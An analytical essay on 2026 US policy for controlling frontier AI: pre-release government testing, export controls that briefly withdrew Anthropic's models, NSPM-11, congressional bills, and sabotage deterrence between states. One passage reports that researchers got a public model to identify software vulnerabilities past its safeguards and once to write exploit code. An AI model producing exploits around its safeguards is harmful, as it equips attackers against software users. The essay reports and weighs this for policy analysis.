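The US government influences new models mainly by testing them before release. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then, Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set out a wider, voluntary scheme. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using a classified test of their ability in cyber operations. Developers can then give agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners, and help the government choose those partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

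A mandatory scheme would probably have needed a new law. Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a permit system that no statute supported. But ten days after the order, the Commerce Department found another way to control a release.

### Two models withdrawn

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and has strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and went to a small group of organisations to use in defending software. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that exploited one.

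On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, use either model. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he named users in China and Russia as the danger in his letter. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

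The legal basis was new in two ways, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its parameters or source code, as controlled technology. The controls also departed from its advice to companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet wasn't an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over such access, which suggests it may have lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but the department lifted the controls on 30 June, so the court may never have to rule.

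The evidence that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous looks weak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could also write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though anyone with access to those models could check it. But the government had to act on a new report within days, and ignoring a real danger might have been much worse than overreacting.

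Anthropic changed the public model to get it back, training a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It also promised government testers earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and a "significant compute allocation" for their research. The new filter is a much clearer effect on a civilian product than any known effect of the Pentagon's contracts.

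### Is it a licence?

OpenAI soon met similar limits. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It had not expected the government to approve each customer or to limit the launch to about 20, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI objected to making such restrictions the "long-term default". The government cleared a broad launch by 8 July.

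*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the scheme voluntary in name only, because any developer who considers refusing knows what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion. Both seem right about the practical effect in June. But a developer could still legally refuse and fight any retaliation in court, and a company with a weaker model may never have to deal with the scheme.

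The White House finished the full framework in August but kept it secret, so outsiders can't judge how it works. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that outsiders couldn't answer, such as which models it covers. People briefed on the framework told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it applies only to closed models with the most advanced abilities, and that it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. During a review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it, and limit its own employees' access.

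Secrecy makes political abuse easier. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who secretly gives his own party early access to a powerful model before an election, or demands changes to what a model may say. It offers no evidence that either has happened. Neither would require much computing, and a published list of trusted partners would make early access much harder to hide.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

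The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, covers the AI that the government itself uses. It requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable a system they depend on, or materially change it without their approval. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, describes the memorandum as inviting companies that accept the Pentagon's demands to work closely with the government.

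The memorandum requires agencies to use AI systems that are "steerable", which it defines as meaning that people can shape their internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives". It also makes research on steering and control a priority for agencies. Civilian developers want steerable models too, so the research could benefit everyone. But if a government could steer a model towards any objective, it would matter a great deal whether the model kept any limits of its own.

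As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The rule also covers subcontractors, and exceptions can last at most a year. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the policies into contract requirements. Hegseth had already adopted this approach at the Pentagon, and the memorandum extends it to intelligence agencies. It makes a company's eligibility for contracts depend on its general conduct as well as its product.

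Its security plans could have a greater effect on how laboratories operate. Agencies were to offer willing developers help with vetting staff, protecting data centres, and stopping rivals from using a model's answers to train copies of it. A laboratory that accepts all this help will work somewhat more like a defence contractor, even if all its customers are civilians. Foreign researchers might find it harder to get a job there, as the June letter briefly showed at Anthropic.

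Much of the rest depends on money or on later documents. The memorandum called for a plan by early September for secure AI data centres and a military test range, both "subject to the availability of appropriations", and Congress hasn't funded the Pentagon's request for such centres. It set the same deadline for the Pentagon to revise its directive on autonomous weapons. It also promised a classified annex, so some of its effects may never become public. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the memorandum's promises on privacy and civil liberties lip service. The memorandum requires agencies to obey the law, but it forbids only surveillance that is "unauthorized or unlawful", so it doesn't stop them from lawfully buying Americans' data.

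### Bills in Congress

Congress could replace these improvised controls with public rules. The first serious attempt was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that included a voluntary federal testing programme and would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act, which would have required large developers to publish reports and undergo independent audits. The bill came only seven weeks after the draft, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

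There were three main proposals by early December, as Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models:

| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Trahan | Creates the regulator but sets no binding federal safety standards | Not law |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Not law |
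| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for some unintended actions by models, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |

Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Putting the regulator in the Commerce Department would not make it purely civilian, since that department imposed the June controls for military reasons. But a law could require the regulator to give developers published standards and a clear right of appeal, both of which they now lack.

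### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also limit each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which sells to the Pentagon.

"Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state close to building AI much smarter than people might soon be able to dominate its rivals, or might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop it first. They could begin with spying, move on to cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and finally bomb data centres or power stations. If every state expects this response, none will try for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors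 think this deterrence already exists and want to make it more stable, for instance by building data centres far from cities and agreeing on inspections. They oppose the kind of crash programme that Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts, because it would invite an attack.

A simple calculation, which is new here, helps to explain the objections. Let p be the rival's estimate of the chance that the project will bring dominance, s the fraction of that chance that sabotage would remove, L the loss if the project succeeds, and C the expected cost of retaliation. Attacking makes sense if:

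p × s × L > C

If L is 100, p is 20% and sabotage would halve the danger, the rival gains 10 by attacking, so it should attack only if it expects to lose less than that to retaliation. If the developer could quickly rebuild or move the work to other data centres, s might be only 10%, and the gain would fall to 2. A threat to attack a country with nuclear weapons would then be hard to believe.

Rivals would also struggle to estimate p. A missile launch is visible, but a better training method may exist only in a few people's heads. A rival that waited until p reached 80% would have more reason to attack, but might find that the new AI had already improved the other side's defences. An early attack might start a war over an ordinary commercial model. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the research organisation RAND also question the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for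 AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence works by threatening revenge after an attack, whereas this scheme requires states to attack first.

These objections make the proposal a poor basis for lasting peace, but states may still try sabotage, because covert attacks are cheap and easy to deny. If fear of sabotage led governments to guard or inspect every large data centre, they would gain a great deal of influence over AI.

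### What controls on computing miss

Limits based on computing power work best against AI that needs a lot of it, and many military systems don't. Lavender and the software that guides drones would fall far below any plausible limit on the computing power used in training. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* that policymakers have focused on whether large models could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They think this has distracted attention from surveillance and targeting, which already endanger civilians.

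This criticism is right about most of the AI that armies now use on the battlefield. It is weaker for cyber operations, where the most capable models have an advantage and take enormous computing power to train. That advantage may not last, since Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, could write the exploit that caused the alarm in June. The June order avoids part of the problem by relying on tests of what a model can do instead of a count of its training operations. But the framework reportedly leaves out open models, which nobody can recall after release.

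### Talks about restraint

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

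Such a promise would be hard to check and easy to keep without real oversight, because an officer who approves a target every few seconds is still technically involved in the decision. An agreement on what the officer must see and how long the review must take would be more useful, but neither government has publicly offered one. An earlier summit in September produced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. These don't limit any weapon, but they could help prevent a war caused by a misunderstanding.

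After 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to write a text and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. The United States wanted a five-year process leading to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Armies will probably field several more generations of drones before any rules apply.

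On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which deals with general AI. The signers, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

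None of these three agreements has stopped a known military project or delayed a model. The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June restricted an AI system more than all three did, and its purpose was to deny rivals an advantage.

### How companies shape the policy

Companies influence security policy as well as obeying it. President Trump was due to sign a version of the June order on 21 May, at a ceremony to which the White House had invited leading AI executives. He rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after the technology investor David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes the final order as a scaled-back version of the draft, but *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) found the two nearly identical. Sacks may therefore have weakened the order, or only delayed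 it by twelve days.

In August, White House staff went through the secret review framework with selected companies, so large developers could comment on rules that their smaller competitors couldn't read. The June controls also began with a company. Mayer Brown reports that a US firm took the concerns about Anthropic's models to senior officials, so one business can set off a security intervention against another. The firm may have acted purely out of concern for safety, but the government will need a way to tell such warnings from attempts to hold back a competitor.

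Commercial demand still determines most of what developers build, and companies rather than governments pay for nearly all the chips. Customers pay for models that can write and debug software, and a model that does this well can also help attackers find security flaws. Companies had already developed that ability when the government reacted to it. There is no public sign that officials told Anthropic or OpenAI to make their general models better at military tasks.

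Governments have more say over who gets the strongest version of a model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are built on the same model, but the public received Fable 5, which has filters, while government-approved organisations received Mythos 5, which has fewer. If officials keep choosing these organisations, developers could go on building models for the civilian market while the state decides which customers may use the models' full abilities.
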